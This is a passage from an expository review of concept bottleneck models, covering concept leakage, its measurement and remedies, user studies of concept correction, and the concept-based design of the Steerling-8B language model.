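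Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a flaw in linear designs. If *h* is the list of numbers that the image network produces, step 3 multiplies it by a matrix *A* and step 4 multiplies the result by a matrix *B*. Together, the two steps compute *BAh*, which is a single linear classifier *Wh* with *W* = *BA*. If the concept list supplies at least as many independent directions as *h* has numbers, *W* can equal any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called.

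Tapli and colleagues confirmed this on 100 ImageNet classes. Linear CBMs were more than 85% accurate even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. With a ReLU added inside the concept predictor, accuracy fell by roughly 25 points when the concepts were irrelevant. High task accuracy in a linear CBM is therefore no evidence that its concepts are relevant, though this flaw doesn't prove that a linear CBM with a sensible list misidentifies its concepts.

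Correcting concept values can also lower accuracy when the concept list was generated automatically. In the robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues tested a label-free CBM with concepts chosen by a language model. Its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.1% when they replaced its concept values with the dataset's labels, and by a similar amount when they instead rounded the model's own values to yes or no. The model had relied on the exact size of the values, which any correction erases.

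### Do these labels match expert annotation?

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from three image-text models with existing annotations on CUB, CelebA (celebrity portraits) and Shapes3d (computer-generated objects). Every method received the same standard list of concepts, so the comparison tests the labelling, not the choice of concepts. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. The table gives averages over the concepts.

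| Labelling model | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The poor results on Shapes3d are surprising, since its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images differ too much from the models' training data. All three models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers expected larger ones to do better.

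CBMs trained on such labels often gave good answers anyway. On Shapes3d, where the task was to spot a red pill, the label-free CBM scored 0.96 out of 1, close to the 0.99 of an ordinary CBM trained on true labels, but its concept score was 0.31 against 0.99. On CelebA, the label-free CBM beat the ordinary CBM on the task (0.99 against 0.95) but did much worse on the concepts (0.41 against 0.75). The concept score is an AUC, for which guessing normally gives 0.5. Averages far below that are hard to interpret, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact scores. VLG-CBM came closest to the ordinary CBM on bird concepts, with 0.79 against 0.91, because Grounding DINO gave it better labels.

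### Unnamed channels and concept embeddings

Another remedy for an incomplete list is to add unnamed channels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a test with three concepts, in which the model had labels for only two and a free third channel that might learn the missing one. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a direct path from the input to the answer may also carry a listed concept, in which case correcting that concept's value doesn't fully correct the model.

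Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, observed this problem in practice. CBMs with many unnamed channels were accurate, but corrections barely affected their accuracy. The researchers proposed giving each concept more room instead. Their model computes two vectors from the image for every concept, *v*⁺ for "present" and *v*⁻ for "absent", and a probability *p* that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

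*p* *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *v*⁻

If *p* is 0.1 and a user knows that the concept is present, the user can correct *p* to 1, and the label predictor then receives *v*⁺ alone. During training, the program corrects each concept with a probability of 25%, so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

One test of the embedding model used six yes-or-no concepts to sort celebrity portraits into 256 classes. Six concepts have only 64 combinations, so a model limited to their true values could predict at most 64 classes. If the classes were equally common, its accuracy could not exceed 25%. The embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network, and it responded well to corrections.

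However, the model computes both vectors from the image, so a correction only chooses between them, and either one can contain much more than the concept. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three architectures that pass on additional information, including concept embeddings, on the robots with unfamiliar feet. None outperformed the ordinary network, even after perfect corrections.

### User studies with emails and sparrows

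Bogani and colleagues tested whether CBMs help people make decisions. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 participants sorted photographs of the two sparrow species. Participants classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them. Each participant received one of four levels of support, assigned at random.

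| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support helped, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But seeing the concepts helped when the model was wrong. Participants who saw them but could not change them were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for participants who saw only the model's answer. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, but they did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the answer.

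Koh and colleagues' program corrected every concept value it was set to correct, but people were less thorough. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. With emails, where concepts like "time pressure" are a matter of judgement, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

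The main evidence for interaction comes from the sparrow participants who used it. They were 86% accurate, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, a narrowly significant difference (*p* = 0.049). These participants may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that selecting participants in the same way made no difference in the email task. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since effort may help more when the concepts are easy to check.

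Changing concepts may also have made people more critical of the model. In both studies, participants who changed concepts gave it lower ratings for its ability to outperform a novice than the answer-only group did. Overall trust did not differ significantly.

The sparrow study excluded 38% of its recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group without support. The remaining members of that group may have been unusually careful, in which case the study understates the benefit of support. Other choices favoured the CBM. The researchers picked photographs in which all six concepts were visible, checked the labels by hand, and gave participants only two species to choose from. With CUB's full list, a user would face 200 species and 112 attributes, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts.

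## Concept leakage: when a named concept carries unnamed information

A concept bottleneck model usually passes each concept to its label predictor as a probability, and the exact size of that number can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose a model has a single concept, "striped", and has to tell male birds from female ones. Half of the birds are male, and stripes are equally common in both sexes. The model produces these values:

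| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Not striped | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If values above 0.5 count as "striped", every concept prediction is correct. But each of the four values belongs to only one sex, so the label predictor can identify the sex of every bird, which it could not do from the true stripe labels. A reader of the explanation would wrongly conclude that stripes distinguish males from females.

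The problem appears when a user intervenes on the concept values. Suppose the label predictor outputs the label of the nearest value in the table. When a user confirms that a striped female is striped, the intervention replaces 0.7 with 1. The nearest value is now 0.9, so the prediction changes to "male". Once the user has confirmed every value, the model labels all striped birds male and all others female. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, even though the user agreed with every concept prediction.

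### Measuring leakage with mutual information

Entropy, *H*(*A*), measures uncertainty in bits: 1 for a fair coin, 0 for something certain. Mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), is the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces the uncertainty about *B*. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues use these quantities to define two kinds of leakage. For a concept with true value *c*ᵢ and predicted value *ĉ*ᵢ, and a correct answer *y*, concept-task leakage is

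CTLᵢ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) / *H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*) / *H*(*y*))

In the example, *H*(*y*) is 1 bit because the sexes are equally common. The predicted value determines the sex, so *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) is 1, and the true concept is unrelated to sex, so *I*(*c*; *y*) is 0. The leakage is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible score.

Inter-concept leakage is the same idea applied to two concepts on the list:

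ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ)))

Suppose the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 depended on a second concept, "long tail", instead of the bird's sex. If each concept applies to half of the birds independently of the other, the four "striped" values are equally common and have an entropy of 2 bits. If the model outputs only 0 or 1 for "long tail", that value has an entropy of 1 bit and can be worked out from the "striped" value. The two values therefore share 1 bit of information, and the score is 1 / √(2 × 1) − 0, or about 0.71.

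High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of shapes, and both identified nearly every concept and class correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model's class accuracy did not fall, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The two models' leakage scores also differed. Across eight datasets, the correlation between a model's concept-task leakage score and the accuracy it lost from such corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older score, computed by training extra networks to predict each concept from the others' values, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

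Scores for single concepts and pairs have a blind spot of their own. Suppose each of two concept values contains a hidden coin flip, and the answer is "yes" when the flips match. Neither value says anything about the answer or about the other value, so both kinds of leakage are 0, yet the two values together give the answer away. The measure that Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose would detect this, because it treats all the concepts jointly:

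*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier on the true concept values and another on the true and predicted values together, then compare how well the two predict the task label. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly followed that amount. A few were negative, which indicates estimation error, since information cannot be negative. The measure ignores leakage between listed concepts because it takes all their true values as known.

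### Knee grades from a single concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found an early sign of leakage by shortening the concept list. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, they trained models to grade knee arthritis with only one of the ten medical findings in the bottleneck, then compared these models with a predictor that received the radiologists' value for the same finding.

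| Model | Error with one finding (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor with the true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one finding as with ten, so its single value must have carried much more information about the grade than the finding it was named after. Margeloiu and colleagues saw no such effect in the other two regimes and suggest that independent training may be the only safe choice. But their figures show that the sequential model had a lower error than the predictor given true values for nine of the ten findings and tied on the other, so a little extra information seems to leak into that model too.

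Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps to show which parts of an image bird models use to predict a concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. This also happened with independent training, although they doubt that existing saliency methods suit bottleneck models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly found that the bird's eye was a common input for several concepts, and that a model could predict bill length without input from the bill. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that all concepts had very similar maps in a chest x-ray model whose concept labels were the same for every image of a class.

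A concept predictor can use the wrong part of an image without leaking information. With the voted labels for birds, a model can recognise the species from any part of the bird and infer the wing pattern from the species. Its output might still be exactly 0 or 1, with no leakage by either definition. Better concept labels would address this problem, but a stricter bottleneck would not.

### Odd and even digits from irrelevant concepts

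Joint training is not the only cause of leakage, because a concept predictor that never sees the task can also leak. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", which is useless for the task. With sequential training, the model was still 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

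The probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and other digits. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher value than one that looks nothing like it, even if both values are close to zero. In this experiment, the "is a 4" value had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction of variation among the images, and that position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

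*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a similar result on artificial data with concepts that were uninformative by design. Label predictors were highly accurate when given the exact ("soft") concept values, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the values were rounded to yes or no ("hard" values).

Rounding does not fully prevent leakage when the list of concepts is long. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random plane in pixel space an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

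| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that saw the pixels directly was 99% accurate.

Random yes-or-no answers help because enough of them give almost every image its own code, and a flexible label predictor can learn which codes go with which class. If two images get different answers to a random question with probability *p*, they get the same answers to *k* independent questions with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 100, that is about 0.003%.

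In the experiment, accuracy with hard values levelled off near 78%, probably because the questions were not independent. Every pixel's weight was between 0 and 1, so each question mostly measured how much ink the digit contained. Even so, anyone who attributes a model's accuracy to 100 sensible concepts should first check how well 100 random ones do.

### What encourages leakage

Joint training directly rewards leakage. Any extra information about the answer lowers the task loss, and encoding it adds little to the concept loss if the values stay on the right side of 0.5. Small differences between values can be enough. In the bird example, 0.99 for striped males and 0.95 for striped females would reveal as much as 0.9 and 0.7 do, and would fit the stripe labels better.

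Putting more weight on the concept loss reduces leakage only up to a point. When Parisini and colleagues raised this weight, *λ*, leakage fell, then levelled off above zero. Beyond a *λ* of about 10, models often learned the task poorly or leaked more again.

The lowest level they could reach was higher when the model passed on logits instead of probabilities. A logit is the logarithm of the odds and has no upper or lower limit. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to logits of 2.9 and 4.6, so a small difference becomes much easier to read. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy task where the true concept values allowed 74.5% accuracy. With a separately trained concept predictor, the model reached 95.9% when the concept values were unbounded and 89.5% when they were limited to between 0 and 1.

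A model can gain more from leakage when its concept list is incomplete. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the inputs depended on three random numbers, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. The model had concept labels for the signs of only two. Those two signs agree half of the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number and the model can only guess, so true concept values allow at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept values also helped to predict the missing sign, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing.

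Adding an unnamed channel for the missing sign did not solve the problem. The channel learned different information from run to run, and sometimes it carried information about the two listed concepts instead.

Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three levels of *λ*. Leakage was higher with the incomplete concept lists in 14 of the 15 cases.

A label predictor can also be too simple for the task. For example, no weighted sum of two true concept values can express a label that is "yes" when exactly one of the concepts is present. A model with a linear label predictor can still succeed if the concept values shift to encode the combination. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, using a linear label predictor on a non-linear task increased leakage in seven of nine cases, and a high *λ* generally did not offset the increase. Developers often choose linear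 label predictors because their weights are easy to read, but this choice can make the concept values harder to interpret.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to train the label predictor on true concept values and round the predicted ones to 0 or 1. In the bird example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, and the information about sex disappears. Models of this kind had leakage scores close to zero in all of Parisini and colleagues' tests, but they are less accurate whenever the concept list is incomplete. Label predictors trained on the true values of the shortened lists were 66% to 84% accurate, compared with practically 100% for the full lists.

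Rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as a 55% chance that a bird has stripes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recovers some of it by averaging many rounded predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. This improved accuracy on artificial tasks where uncertainty about the concepts matters. Averaging soft predictions in the same way improved accuracy further, and the paper attributes this extra gain to leakage.

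In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed two additions to hard models. The first predicts the concepts in sequence, so that the model can use relationships between concepts explicitly instead of encoding them in the concept values. The second is a side channel, a set of unnamed variables that carries information missing from the concept list. A side channel preserves accuracy, but Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely on it so heavily that the model bypasses the concepts.

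Another approach, concept whitening, gives each concept its own axis in a layer and removes the correlations between axes. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on digits with the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3", and could still predict each concept from any of the axes. This is partly because uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square but completely determines it.

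Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these models leak because the concept loss requires each value to contain its concept but does not prevent it from containing more. One value could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective. They add a penalty on *I*(*z*ⱼ; *x* | *c*ⱼ), the information that the value *z*ⱼ holds about the input *x* beyond the concept *c*ⱼ.

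For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the value and a fixed target, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. If the values averaged 3.4 for striped males and 2.6 for striped females before the noise was added, the best guess of a striped bird's sex from the noisy value would be right only 66% of the time. The penalty pulls both averages toward 3, which makes the guess even less accurate.

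The fixed targets also make corrections better defined. In a model that uses logits, "certainly present" corresponds to infinity, so Koh and colleagues substituted the 95th percentile of the values in the data. The same rule in the bird example would set every corrected "striped" to 0.9, which also means "male". Almudévar and colleagues report that their models are easier to interpret and correct than the alternatives. But if the penalty works perfectly, the label predictor receives only the listed concepts, which limit its accuracy.

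Developers can also constrain the reasoning after the bottleneck, for instance by fixing the sign of a concept's weight to match expert opinion. This restricts how the label predictor uses a value, not what information the value contains. It can also make correcting concepts less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight for "has knees" in their robot task to be zero or positive. This assumption was plausible but wrong, and the constraint set the weight to zero. The model became more accurate before corrections, because its knee detector was no better than guessing. But perfect corrections of all concepts added only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

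Leakage caused by a poor concept list can help reveal the problem with the list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy with soft and hard concept values, since a large gap may mean that the list needs new or more specific concepts. Parisini and colleagues recommend estimating the highest accuracy the list allows before building the model. If that accuracy is too low and no further labels are available, they conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model.

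### Leakage in different architectures

Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a mixture of two vectors, leak by design. Parisini and colleagues found that these models were more accurate when their vectors held more information about the answer, and that their accuracy was unrelated to how well they predicted the concepts. Earlier experiments had shown that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left the models' accuracy essentially unchanged.

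More concept supervision helps in ordinary bottleneck models, but it did not help here. As Parisini and colleagues increased it, leakage disappeared from the concept probabilities, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts. The label predictor reads the vectors, so a score computed from the probabilities alone would miss this leakage.

They also identified a form of leakage that makes corrections look better than they are. Because training includes corrections, these models can learn to store more information about the label in the vector that a correction selects than in the other. A correction then helps partly because it selects the more informative vector, whatever the concept means. This effect appeared in an artificial dataset and in the bird data, but not in three other datasets.

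Skirzyński and colleagues compared four architectures on their robots by replacing predicted concept values with true ones. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three settings in which up to one, up to three or all concepts were corrected.

| Architecture | Correct list, true labels | Incomplete list, labels from CLIP | List written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
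| CBM (label-free in the last two columns) | +7.4 | −14.7 | −7.7 |
| Concept embeddings | +4.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Probabilistic CBM | +1.7 | −3.5 | −6.2 |
| Energy-based CBM (ECBM) | −0.2 | −16.3 | −16.2 |

As in the earlier test of the label-free CBM, rounding alone caused about the same loss, so the losses in the last two columns come from erasing leaked information.

The near-zero changes for concept embeddings do not rule out leakage, because those models received few corrections, on only about 5% of robots. In the test on robots with unfamiliar feet, a probe trained on their embeddings could distinguish pointed from flat feet 99% of the time, although no listed concept recorded this difference. Probes trained only on familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones. The information had leaked into the embeddings, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar robots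 could not reliably use.

Low leakage scores require even more caution with the ECBM. Before any correction, it uses one shared encoding of the image to detect the concepts and predict the label. Information about the label can bypass the concept values, so a leakage score computed from those values could be close to zero even when the prediction depends on much other information. The drop of 16 points after corrections better indicates how much the model relies on that encoding.

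Poor concept prediction can also produce a low leakage score. If a predicted value contains less information about the task label than the true concept does, the difference in the formula for concept-task leakage is negative, and the formula sets it to zero. A near-zero score is therefore evidence of little leakage only if the concept predictions are accurate and the score covers everything the label predictor receives.

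### Is leakage always harmful?

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the danger. A model uses concepts such as tumour grade to recommend cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this, so it may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly erase or change that information, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

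Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete and few people will use a model that gives up much of its accuracy. He therefore argues for controlling leakage rather than eliminating it. Benign leakage, as he defines it, requires each concept's representation to split into a part *C̄*ᵢ, which a correction replaces, and a remainder *R*ᵢ, which it leaves unchanged.

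- **Sufficiency:** *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The remainders contain everything the input *X* reveals about the answer *Y* beyond the listed concepts *C*.
- **Localisation:** *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ), where −*i* means all concepts except the *i*-th. The replaceable part contributes as much about the answer as the true concept would.

To encourage sufficiency and localisation, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the task loss after all concepts are corrected. Under idealised assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. Localisation is harder to optimise, but he expects it to follow because networks tend to find simple solutions, and using the corrected values is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

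In his main experiment, models identified 200 bird species using 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model, which also had 500 unnamed channels and the extra training term, was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM. It predicted the concepts about as well (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939). It also responded well to corrections, as did several other leaky designs once he added the term. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless.

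His evidence that the leaky model is equally interpretable is weaker. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two label predictors. On average, the predictors shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two independent CBMs trained from different random starts (4.45). But this comparison ignores the combined effect of the other inputs. If five concepts had weights of 1 and 500 unnamed channels had weights of 0.1, the channels could contribute up to ten times as much in total at equal activations. The gain of almost 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed channels determine many of the answers.

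Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can only partly explain its predictions. This is true for explanations of why a bird belongs to its species. But a strict bottleneck is clearly better for explaining why the model gave its answer, because the listed concept values and the label predictor fully determine that answer. A birdwatcher may gladly accept a partial explanation in return for accuracy, while a doctor who has to check each recommendation may not. Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside the concern that leakage makes it easier for models to learn misleading shortcuts, which he considers legitimate but not specific to concept-based models.

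### Harm from partial corrections

A few months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. For example, in an invented case simpler than the one in their proof, the correct answer equals the only concept, and the concept predictor is wrong 10% of the time. An unnamed channel signals when the prediction is wrong, and the label predictor then reverses the predicted value.

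| True concept and correct answer | Predicted concept | Unnamed channel | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Keep" | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | "Reverse" | Yes | No |
| No | No | "Keep" | No | No |
| No | Yes | "Reverse" | No | Yes |

Without corrections, the model is always right. Correcting the concept doesn't update the unnamed channel, so the label predictor reverses a value that is now correct. Every correction that changes the concept's value therefore turns a right answer into a wrong one. Yet the example meets both conditions exactly. Once the true concept is known, neither the image nor the channel adds information about the answer, and given the channel, the predicted concept determines the answer just as the true one does. Verghese and colleagues also prove that corrections can increase the expected squared error by any amount,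 even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired.

They mainly test partial corrections, since few users will check every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga's training term applies only when all concepts are correct, so it doesn't directly constrain how the model behaves when only some have been corrected. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases the task loss.

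They drew 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and trained three models on each, all with unnamed channels. They then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders and recorded the average task loss after each step. An order counted as harmful if the loss ever rose above its starting value.

| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest increase along the way | Harmful orders | Species accuracy |
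|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra term | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| Espinosa Zarlenga's term | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Both terms | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, making all the corrections helped slightly on average, but in most orders of correction the result at some stage was still worse than with no corrections. Adding the second term made such stages rarer and much less harmful, and barely reduced accuracy. Concept prediction got somewhat worse, as its mean squared error rose from 0.141 without extra terms to 0.156 with the first and 0.146 with both. Corrections also tended to do more harm when the concept list left more of the task unexplained.

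The share of harmful orders overstates the problem, because it counts even tiny increases in loss, and the average increases were small. But these are averages over many images, so a correction that makes the model's predictions much worse for a few birds might barely affect them. The corrections were also always right, whereas real users sometimes make mistakes.

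## Steerling-8B: a language model built on 33,000 named concepts

Unnamed channels also make up most of the concept layer in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. The model scores each possible next word by adding up contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 unnamed ones and a remainder. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (August 2026) called it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The results below come from Guide Labs, mainly from its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can check these results because the model's weights are public.

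### How Guide Labs built the Atlas dictionary

A concept dictionary for a language model has to cover most of what people write about. Guide Labs used other models to draft one, called Atlas, in four steps.

1. **Tag.** Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and have Mistral-Small-3.1, an open-weight language model, write free-form tags for each. A passage about rare Pokémon got tags such as "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "technical". This produced about 14 million different tags.
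2. **Cluster.** Convert each tag into 768 numbers that reflect its meaning, and sort the tags into 80,000 clusters of neighbours, so that "missing dog" and "missing pet incident" end up together. Discard the roughly 17,000 clusters that Mistral rates as incoherent.
3. **Name.** Show Mistral 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and have it write a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description. Merge near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, to which Guide Labs added some 126 labels for tone, demographic references and safety-related content.
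4. **Annotate.** Train a smaller model to predict the concepts in a chunk, then run it on the whole training collection of 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

Mistral also scored the results from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50 and the smaller model's predictions 2.94. Those predictions are Steerling's training labels, so a typical label names something only moderately present in its chunk. Madsen and colleagues count any score of 2 or more as a success, although 2 means "tangentially related". People who rated a sample of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

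Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and analysis, geometry and algebra alone account for more than 3,700. The researchers say this reflects the training text rather than anyone's view of what matters, but Mistral's vocabulary also limits the list.

### How people rated the names

A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept, they listed the words unusually frequent in its chunks. If "verdict" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks labelled "criminal trials" and 0.004% of all words, it is 50 times as frequent in those chunks as overall and ranks high on the list.

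In the first part of the study, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They suggested names and rated how clearly the words formed a concept. In 303 responses, they rated the words a recognizable concept 55% of the time, borderline 27% of the time and incoherent or noisy 17% of the time.

In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same lists, without knowing who or what had written each name. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters did not approve every plausible name.

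This part covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the dictionary, and 20 of them supplied 160 of the 205 sets of ratings. The ratings are good evidence that the naming procedure usually works, but they give little indication of how many of the 33,000 names are wrong. The comparison with human names is also uneven, because Mistral was given the tags, while the people were given only the word lists.

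The study also tests the dictionary, not Steerling. To check what the model had learned, the researchers listed the output tokens that each concept promotes most and had Mistral rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

### Splitting a token's score into three parts

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. For each position, 32 layers produce a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. In most language models, a linear output layer then scores each token *y* in the vocabulary by multiplying each number in *h* by the matching weight in a list *W*ᵧ and adding up the products. A higher score makes the token more likely.

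Steerling first splits the hidden state:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

Every named concept has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1, which the model computes from *h*. The known part *k̂* is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The discovered part *û* is the same kind of sum over 101,196 concepts without labels. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts for each token. The residual *ε* is whatever remains of *h*. Because the output layer is linear, the score splits in the same way:

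score(*y*) = *k̂*·*W*ᵧ + *û*·*W*ᵧ + *ε*·*W*ᵧ

Suppose that *h* has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the output weights for the token "guilty" are (2, 1). The score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. With invented concepts, it could split like this:

| Part | Activation | Vector | Product | Contribution to "guilty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: "criminal trials" | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| Known: "news reporting" | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
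| Discovered: no. 501 | 0.6 | (1, 2) | (0.6, 1.2) | 2.4 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.6, 0.3) | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | | **(3, 2)** | **8.0** |

The named vectors get their meaning from training. The labels mark which concepts occur in a chunk but not at which token, so training uses the probability that a concept is active at least once in the chunk. If its activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and training pushes it towards 1 if the chunk has the label. The discovered concepts learn to reproduce what the labelled ones don't capture, with a penalty for overlapping with them. They are named only afterwards, from the tokens they favour. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes discovered concepts for British spellings and garbled characters.

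### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a score by adding the absolute values of the known and discovered parts, then dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all three parts. In the example, this is (4.1 + 2.4) / 8 = 81%. Steerling's average on held-out text is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual.

The 87.6% combines named and discovered concepts, so the share that passes through the dictionary is smaller by an unknown amount. In the example, that share would be 51%. Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look unimportant. If the known part contributed 10, the discovered part −9 and the residual 1, the concepts' share would be 95%, even though the residual would supply half of the final score of 2.

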